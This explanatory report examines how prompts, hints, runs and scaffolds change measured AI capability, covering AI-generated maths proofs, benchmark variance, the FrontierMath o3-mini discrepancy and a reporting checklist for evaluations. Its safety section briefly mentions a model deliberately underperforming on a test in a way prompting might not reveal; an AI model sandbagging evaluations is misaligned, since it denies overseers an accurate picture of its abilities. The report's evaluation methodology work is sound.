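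*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) avoids this in an offline rerun of the third round by removing the statements from the input. But a second language model graded that rerun by comparing its results with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs, so its grades shouldn't be compared with those of First Proof's referees.

### How many problems did they try?

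On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released far more proofs from an internal model than before. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

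This was a big improvement on most earlier announcements, which gave what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". With both numbers, we can work out that about 9 percent of the problems led to a result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI's repository lists 63 percent of the results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. Another 27 percent of the results settle special cases. Overall, 42 percent of the results come with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

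But the number of problems a model solves depends on how many runs it gets at each one. A model that solves each problem in 2 percent of runs will solve nearly 10 percent of the problems if it gets five runs at each. To know how likely one prompt is to work, we also need the number of runs per problem.

The three-hour average has a similar limitation, because it covers only the attempts that produced results. If the failed attempts took just as long, the model worked for about 32 hours per result. Some results may also have taken much more or less time than the average. Perhaps the most important paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, this result didn't come from the standard procedure.

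It's also hard to judge how much the prompts helped. Willison had asked to see OpenAI's prompts after its smaller release in August, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the October results. For the others, "a single prompt" could mean anything from the bare question to a detailed plan. The ten are useful examples, but they weren't chosen at random, so we can infer less from them about the rest.

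### Conjectures chosen at random

Jenne and colleagues' study of random conjectures has a clearer denominator. They began with 3,030 conjectures from recent preprints and removed those that seemed settled or came from outside mathematics, leaving 1,924. They then chose 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures couldn't dominate the sample.

The table breaks down their three passes, each of which covered only the conjectures still unresolved.

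| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The share with a proposed solution fell from 41 percent in the first pass to 22 and then 18 percent. The first pass had already removed the easier conjectures, so the drop doesn't mean the stronger models did worse.

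Jenne and colleagues allowed search only in the first pass. They then turned it off because GPT-5.6 Sol had made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, and some of its responses looked more like literature reviews than attempts at a proof. Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, though the model also gave an independent argument for three of those nine. Some conjectures from the previous few months therefore already had public proofs before the test.

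The later passes resemble a session in one respect, since each model received the earlier failed attempts. Astra built on that work in seven of the 11 proofs from the third pass and took a different approach in the other four. This suggests that notes from failed runs can be useful. But both the model and the notes changed between passes, and Jenne and colleagues didn't test Astra on the conjectures without the notes. It might have found the same seven proofs without them.

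The failed attempts also looked better than they were. They typically contained five to eight lemmas or other statements with proofs, but neither the number of these statements nor the length of an attempt predicted whether the next pass would succeed. A comparison between a session and a prompt should therefore count finished proofs rather than apparent progress.

Other studies where the number of attempted problems is known report very different success rates. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used agents that write proofs in Lean. Their best agent settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

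| Problems | Solved | Share | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | Lean |
| Number sequences (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | 44 of 492 | 9% | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | About 234 of 4,000 | 6% | Lean for some |
| Random conjectures (Jenne and colleagues) | About 105 of 200 | 53% | The same models that solved them |
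| First Proof's third round, GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 70% | Expert referees |

Both the models and the problems differ between these rows. First Proof used problems that people had already solved in a few pages, whereas the Erdős problems were still open after many attempts. A rate from one list can't serve as the baseline for a session on a problem from another, so a fair comparison needs to use the same theorem for the session and the single prompt.

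### An experiment on one theorem

To find out why a prepared prompt works better than a session, we need a theorem that someone has proved but not published. Without a proof, nobody could write accurate hints. We also need to run the experiment with search turned off, on a dated version of the model that predates any public proof and that the developer will keep available until the experiment is over.

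Every run gets the same settings, the same instructions about when to stop, and the same limit of, say, a million output tokens. Tokens from parallel agents and abandoned chats count towards the limit. Each run submits one proof. The runs fall into five conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare question | The exact statement, with a request to prove or refute it |
| Truth value added | The same, plus whether the statement is true |
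| Approach added | The same, plus one sentence naming the approach that works |
| Session summary added | The bare question, plus notes from an unfinished session |
| Live session | The bare question, then replies from a mathematician who doesn't know the proof |

The second and third conditions measure the effects of two of the hints discussed earlier. The notes for the fourth condition should come from a session stopped before it reached a proof, and whoever writes them shouldn't know the proof either. Otherwise parts of the answer will gradually get into the notes, as probably happened with SonOfLilit's guidance for the Jacobian counterexample.

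As described earlier, comparing results from the bare question with those from the prompt that names the approach can tell luck from hints. If runs with the summary do better than live sessions, the long conversation may be harming the model's performance, or the mathematician may be steering it badly. Blanking the model's old replies in the failed sessions and letting it continue, the method of Li and colleagues, would help tell these two explanations apart.

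Before grading, someone removes phrases such as "as you suggested", which would reveal a live session, but leaves the mathematics alone. Two referees then grade each proof against a passing standard agreed on in advance, without knowing whether the proof came from a session or a single prompt.

The number of runs depends on how large a difference we want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in two conditions and p̄ is their average, the usual estimate for each condition is

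n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance, called the power, of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 20 and 60 percent, p̄ is 0.4, so

n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.632]² / 0.16 ≈ 22.3,

which rounds up to 23 runs per condition, or 115 in all. An exact test, which is safer with such small counts, needs about 28 per condition. Telling 20 percent from 40 percent takes 82. Five conditions also allow ten comparisons between pairs, and testing all of them at the 5 percent level would often produce at least one false alarm. The experimenters should therefore choose the few comparisons that matter before they start.

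The theorem also has to be neither too easy nor too hard. If every condition succeeds nearly every time, there is nothing to compare. If the bare question fails in all 23 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 15 percent. A few trial runs beforehand would help avoid both problems.

The scripted runs may be cheap. GPT-6 Astra attempted ten First Proof problems for $36, and at that rate the 92 runs in the first four conditions would cost about $330. Grading would be much harder to arrange, because there would be 115 proofs, nearly three times as many as First Proof's thirty referees handled in two days. Requiring proofs in Lean would remove most of the grading work, but a model that had found a proof could then fail because it is bad at writing Lean.

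Live sessions require the most time and people. If each lasted as long as the one on Nesterov's method, 23 of them would take 276 hours. Each session also needs a new mathematician, because one who has seen the proof can't take part again. Doing three times as many scripted runs as sessions would reduce the number of sessions needed, since 15 sessions and 45 runs of the prompt being compared give about the same statistical power as 23 of each.

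A better plan may be to use many theorems instead of one. Each mathematician could hold one session on each of several unrelated theorems, and the experimenters could compare every session with one-shot runs on the same theorem. They would learn less about each theorem but would find out whether the difference between sessions and prompts holds beyond a single case.

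## What should an evaluation report when the result depends on the prompt?

Most evaluations measure a general ability rather than the ability to prove a single theorem. They usually report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in a fixed set, called a benchmark. People use these scores to choose between models, and developers use them to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. But the same model can get quite different scores on the same questions.

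### How far a score moves when the task stays the same

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, tested five models on three benchmarks in 100 versions with the same meaning. The versions differed in details such as the wording of the instructions, the labels on the answer choices and the spacing. The models' scores overlapped so much that there was often no clear winner, and a developer could have picked a version that favoured its own model. *ReliableEval* recommends testing enough versions for the average score to fall within one percentage point of the true average at least 90 percent of the time. The number needed depends on the model and the benchmark.

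Scores also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random draws. One of their tests was a school competition with 30 problems, so each problem was worth 3.3 points. In a later set of ten runs, the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7 percent on this test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. An average of ten runs, the minimum they recommend for a test this small, has a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Changing the temperature shifted some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers shifted them by up to 8. Other teams had used reinforcement learning to improve this DeepSeek model, but after repeated runs most of their versions were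 not clearly better than the original.

Rankings can change even when the differences between runs are modest. For *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025), Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues ran eight models three times on 105 maths problems, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. Ten of the twelve single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the combined result. Large differences were more robust, and using three runs instead of one changed none of the statistical verdicts on whether a model differed from the leader. A single run may therefore be enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two models with similar scores.

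All the models in these three studies are now old. In October 2026, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reported results for two newer ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, though developers have since replaced these too. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the word-level change that hurt scores most, such as adding typos or extra spaces, lowered Opus's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing the questions lowered Opus's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Among six open models, a single harmless change altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases.

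To measure how much wording matters, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Part of the variance in correctness comes from some questions being harder than others, and the rest comes from answers that change between differently worded versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every version and another in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.1875, and the second part makes up 0.125 of it, or two thirds. But a model that ignored the wording and guessed on the second question would give the same result. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their figures for the second part are upper limits on the effect of wording. Those figures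 reach about half the total variance for most of the open models.

Randomness alone can have a large effect on the results of long tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 software problems, with ten runs for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. Scores from runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different strategies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from this study, according to which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

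Differences on a single task can be much larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third.

Some of the reported sensitivity also appears to come from the marking. A program that looks for "Answer: B" may mark "The correct choice is B" as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that scores varied much less between prompts when another language model marked the answers, or when the marking rules were better. In a test described in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an open model answered 198 science questions with different prompts and temperatures. Its scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, no more than they vary between identical runs. On software tasks, however, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

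For a modern reasoning model, the exact phrasing of a short question may therefore matter less than the older studies suggest. Searching for a proof is more like the software tasks, because the model takes many steps and the result depends on its tools and budget. A hint also differs from a paraphrase because it gives the model new information.

### Did o3-mini score 32 percent or 11 percent?

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark provides an early example of how much the method can matter. In January, OpenAI (2025) reported that its model o3-mini solved over 32 percent of the problems on the first attempt, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool. OpenAI called the figure provisional. Epoch AI ran the same model with its own scaffold and measured 11 percent.

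Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, it may have used more test-time compute, and the two organisations tested different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch. The difference in problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A score of 32 percent on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. If all 180 problems were among Epoch's 290, those answers alone would have given the model 20 percent on the larger set.

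Some evidence suggests that the discrepancy came from a difference in compute. In the comments on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's lead mathematician Elliot Glazer says that the reasoning in the high-scoring run was extremely long, and that the model often caught its own errors and went back until it found a solution it was confident in. He was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that level of performance from o3-mini.

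OpenAI also had better access to the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and could see the statements and solutions of all but 50. A developer with this access could adapt its scaffold to the benchmark without training a model on the answers, though there is no direct evidence of how much this affected the score. Both scores also come from a flawed version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

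The scores of 32 and 11 percent may both be accurate. The 11 percent score is a better guide for someone deciding whether to use the public model, and the 32 percent score is more relevant to someone asking what the model could do with more resources. Readers can't interpret either score without a description of the method.

OpenAI's announcement also includes a cleaner comparison, in which o3-mini scored 39 percent on 477 software tasks with an open-source scaffold and 61 percent with an internal one that OpenAI describes as "maximum capability elicitation". The model, tasks and evaluator were the same, so most of the 22-point difference probably comes from the scaffold and what it allowed the model to do.

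### What successes and failures can prove

One checked proof shows that a model can prove a theorem with the help it received, but failed attempts can't show that the model is unable to prove it, because they are evidence only about the procedures that people tried.

Suppose a prompt fails in all 100 independent runs. Its success rate is probably no higher than 3 percent, since a prompt with that rate would fail 100 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time. But a rate of 1 percent is still plausible, because it would produce 100 failures 37 percent of the time. At that rate, 500 attempts would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one success.

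Trying different prompts makes a negative result more general, but only to a point. If 20 prompts by one writer all fail, probably no more than 14 percent of the prompts that person would write would succeed. People who know the subject better or have more time to experiment might write different kinds of prompts, which this estimate doesn't cover.

The strength of a negative result depends on how likely the evaluators were to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose they initially see a 30 percent chance that some practical procedure would get a model to do a task. If their tests would find such a procedure 80 percent of the time when one exists, failing to find one lowers that chance to about 8 percent. If their tests would find it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 26 percent.

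Evaluators rarely know how good they are at finding prompts. They could estimate this by giving the same team tasks the model is known to be able to do, without the prompts that work. If the team usually failed to find a working prompt, its failures on other tasks would be weak evidence that the model can't do them.

### Why the elicitation gap matters for safety

The elicitation gap matters especially when a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do something. The developer usually compares a measured score with a threshold, but the risk depends on what a determined user could get from the model, which may be much more than the developer measured.

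If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that solved half of the 477 software tasks, an evaluator using the open-source scaffold would have concluded that o3-mini, at 39 percent, didn't need them. With OpenAI's internal scaffold, the model would have met the threshold. Even that result is only a lower limit on what the model could do, since nobody can rule out a better scaffold.

The gap between a published score and what people can achieve with the model may also widen after release, as users find better prompts and build better tools for the same model. In Huang's sum-product study, GPT-5.5 Pro could already disprove the conjecture before anyone knew to ask it to. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can't withdraw the model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, and more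 prompting might not reveal this.

### Measures for different questions

An average success rate is not always the most useful result. Bjarnason and colleagues report a mean of 34.4 percent over ten runs for a coding agent built on DeepSWE-preview. The agent would solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five.

If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, the agent would solve 88 percent of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5 percent on all five. The actual figures are much closer together, so the tasks must differ a great deal in difficulty. The agent nearly always solves some of them and almost never solves many others. The mean doesn't show this variation, and it would poorly predict the agent's success rate on most individual tasks.

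Results at different compute budgets measure the effect of compute rather than the prompt. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on a set of puzzles with limited compute and 88 percent without that limit. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model, so these scores don't apply to it.

Evaluators can vary hints in the same way, as Hasan and colleagues did when they ran olympiad problems with and without a short sketch of the solution.

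| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean success rate | How often will a single attempt work? |
| Best of k | Will at least one of k attempts work? |
| All of k | Will it work every time in k attempts? |
| Success by amount of computation | Would a larger budget help? |
| Success by hint level | How much does the user need to know already? |

Best of k suits a mathematician with a proof checker, who can discard the failures. It may also be the right measure for misuse, if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success. All of k is better for an agent that works unsupervised and whose mistakes have serious consequences. An evaluator should choose k before seeing the results, to match the number of attempts a real user could make.

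### From a score to an estimate of ability

A benchmark score is evidence about a model's ability rather than a direct reading of it. Jo and Wilson make this explicit by breaking the score on a question into parts:

score = θ + s + r + g + ε.

Here θ is the model's true performance on the question, s is the effect of the wording, r is the effect of settings such as temperature, g is the effect of the surrounding context and ε is chance. Repeating the same prompt reduces the uncertainty from chance but leaves the other effects in place. If the average settles at 65 percent, true performance might be 65 percent, or it might be 60 percent with a wording that adds 5 points, and only testing other wordings can distinguish these cases.

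If the evaluator keeps the results for each prompt, the same runs can provide both Jo and Wilson's average over wordings and the result for the most effective wording, which matters more for safety.

The Bayesian method of Hariri and colleagues gives an estimate of the success rate as well as an interval. For a single question, if every rate is equally likely at the start, the estimate after c successes in n runs is

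(c + 1) / (n + 2).

Huang's seven successes in eight runs give an estimated success rate of 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 97 percent. After no successes in 100 runs, the estimate is about 1 percent rather than zero.

Hariri and colleagues suggest that evaluators can count results from an earlier version of the same model as extra runs, instead of starting by treating every success rate as equally likely. In their simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new runs, but too much old data made rankings worse when there were more new runs. This approach could be misleading for open theorems, because a new model may solve a problem that its predecessor always failed to solve.

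They also advise against declaring a winner while two models' intervals overlap, which is a cautious rule. Suppose one model scores 60 percent and another 68 percent, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their 95 percent intervals, roughly 54 to 66 and 62 to 74, overlap. But the standard deviation of the difference is about 4.2 points, and another formula in the same paper gives a 97 percent chance that the second model is better. Someone choosing a model for everyday use might reasonably act on that.

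None of these intervals accounts for prompts that nobody tried. An evaluator can be very sure that a prompt works less than 1 percent of the time and still know little about how often a better prompt would work.

### How much help is too much?

The word "capability" can lose its meaning if evaluators can always try a better prompt or a larger budget. A prompt can contain the whole proof, and with enough attempts even a program that types random characters will eventually produce any proof that Lean accepts. Evaluators could therefore never conclude that a model lacks an ability.

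An evaluation should limit both the tokens a model uses and the help it gets. For example, it can report the highest success rate that people have achieved on a theorem with at most a million tokens per run and no hint beyond the statement, rather than whether the model can prove the theorem. Better elicitation can still raise this figure, but its meaning is definite. The elicitation gap is then the difference between the measured rate and the highest rate possible within the same limits.

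The right limits on spending and help depend on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. A company choosing a coding tool might allow a dollar per task, whereas a government worried about a well-funded attacker should allow much more. The help given to the model should match what the users in question already know. If a model completes a dangerous task only when an expert supplies the plan, it may be of little use to a beginner, although it could still save the expert time.

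The effort of finding the prompt is harder to account for. An evaluator might spend a month developing a prompt that takes ten minutes to run. That development time matters when estimating how soon someone else will find the prompt. But once the prompt is public, anyone can copy it, so a safety assessment shouldn't count on the effort of finding it to keep people from using the ability.

### What evaluators do about the gap

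Evaluators need different methods for comparing models and for finding the limits of what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's account of benchmarking, a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare agents, but assessing those limits requires leading products such as Claude Code. A standard scaffold treats every model alike, although it may suit some better than others. Tuning the scaffold for each model shows the upper limit better, but may also fit the scaffold too closely to the test.

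Another way to estimate the upper limit is to take the best result. When Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, it uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. This prevents a bad setting from lowering a model's score but can overstate its ability, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. If four settings are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the four will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Running the winning setting again, preferably on new questions, removes this bias.

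Reading the failed attempts can also narrow the gap by revealing failures that METR's guidance calls spurious. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its failures came from refusals, broken tools or a misunderstood answer format. Fixing these problems could raise its score to as much as 50. The online service that runs the model can also cause spurious failures. Epoch AI found that some services for open models returned empty or incomplete answers before reaching the token limit.

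In research that the UK AI Security Institute cites, elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times the training compute would, which suggests how large the gap could be. A developer that tests a model with only a simple prompt might therefore assume that users will get results more typical of a much larger model.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of a task, is a stronger form of elicitation. It can reduce refusals and teach a model to use unfamiliar tools, but it can also teach the skill the evaluator is trying to measure. Success after 50 examples is therefore better evidence that the original model had the skill than success after 50,000. If users can fine-tune the model, it matters less whether the model already had the skill, because they could teach it the same way.

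Evaluators can't try every prompt and scaffold, so developers can add a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent and better scaffolds have added 22 points in the past, the developer could introduce safeguards at 28 percent. This works only if future gains are no larger than past ones. But a large margin will sometimes delay a harmless model or restrict how people can use it. The developer should publish the measured score and the margin so that others can judge whether the margin is large enough.

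### A reporting checklist

A report on a capability test, whether it covers one theorem or a whole benchmark, should include:

- **Model:** the exact version and its date, all settings, and whether it could search the web or might have seen the answers in training.
- **Prompt:** the full text, including system prompts and later messages, with a note of what its writer knew about the solution.
- **Selection:** how many prompts and settings people tried, and how they chose the ones they reported.
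- **Help and tools:** every hint or human reply, and the scaffold with its tools.
- **Budget:** the tokens, time and money allowed per run, what each run used, and any fine-tuning or other work beforehand.
- **Results:** the number of runs and successes for each prompt, including failed and unfinished runs, with an interval for the success rate.
- **Marking:** who or what checked the answers, and the standard for a pass.
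- **For a claim that a model can't do something:** the elicitation methods tried, the causes of the failures, and the safety margin.
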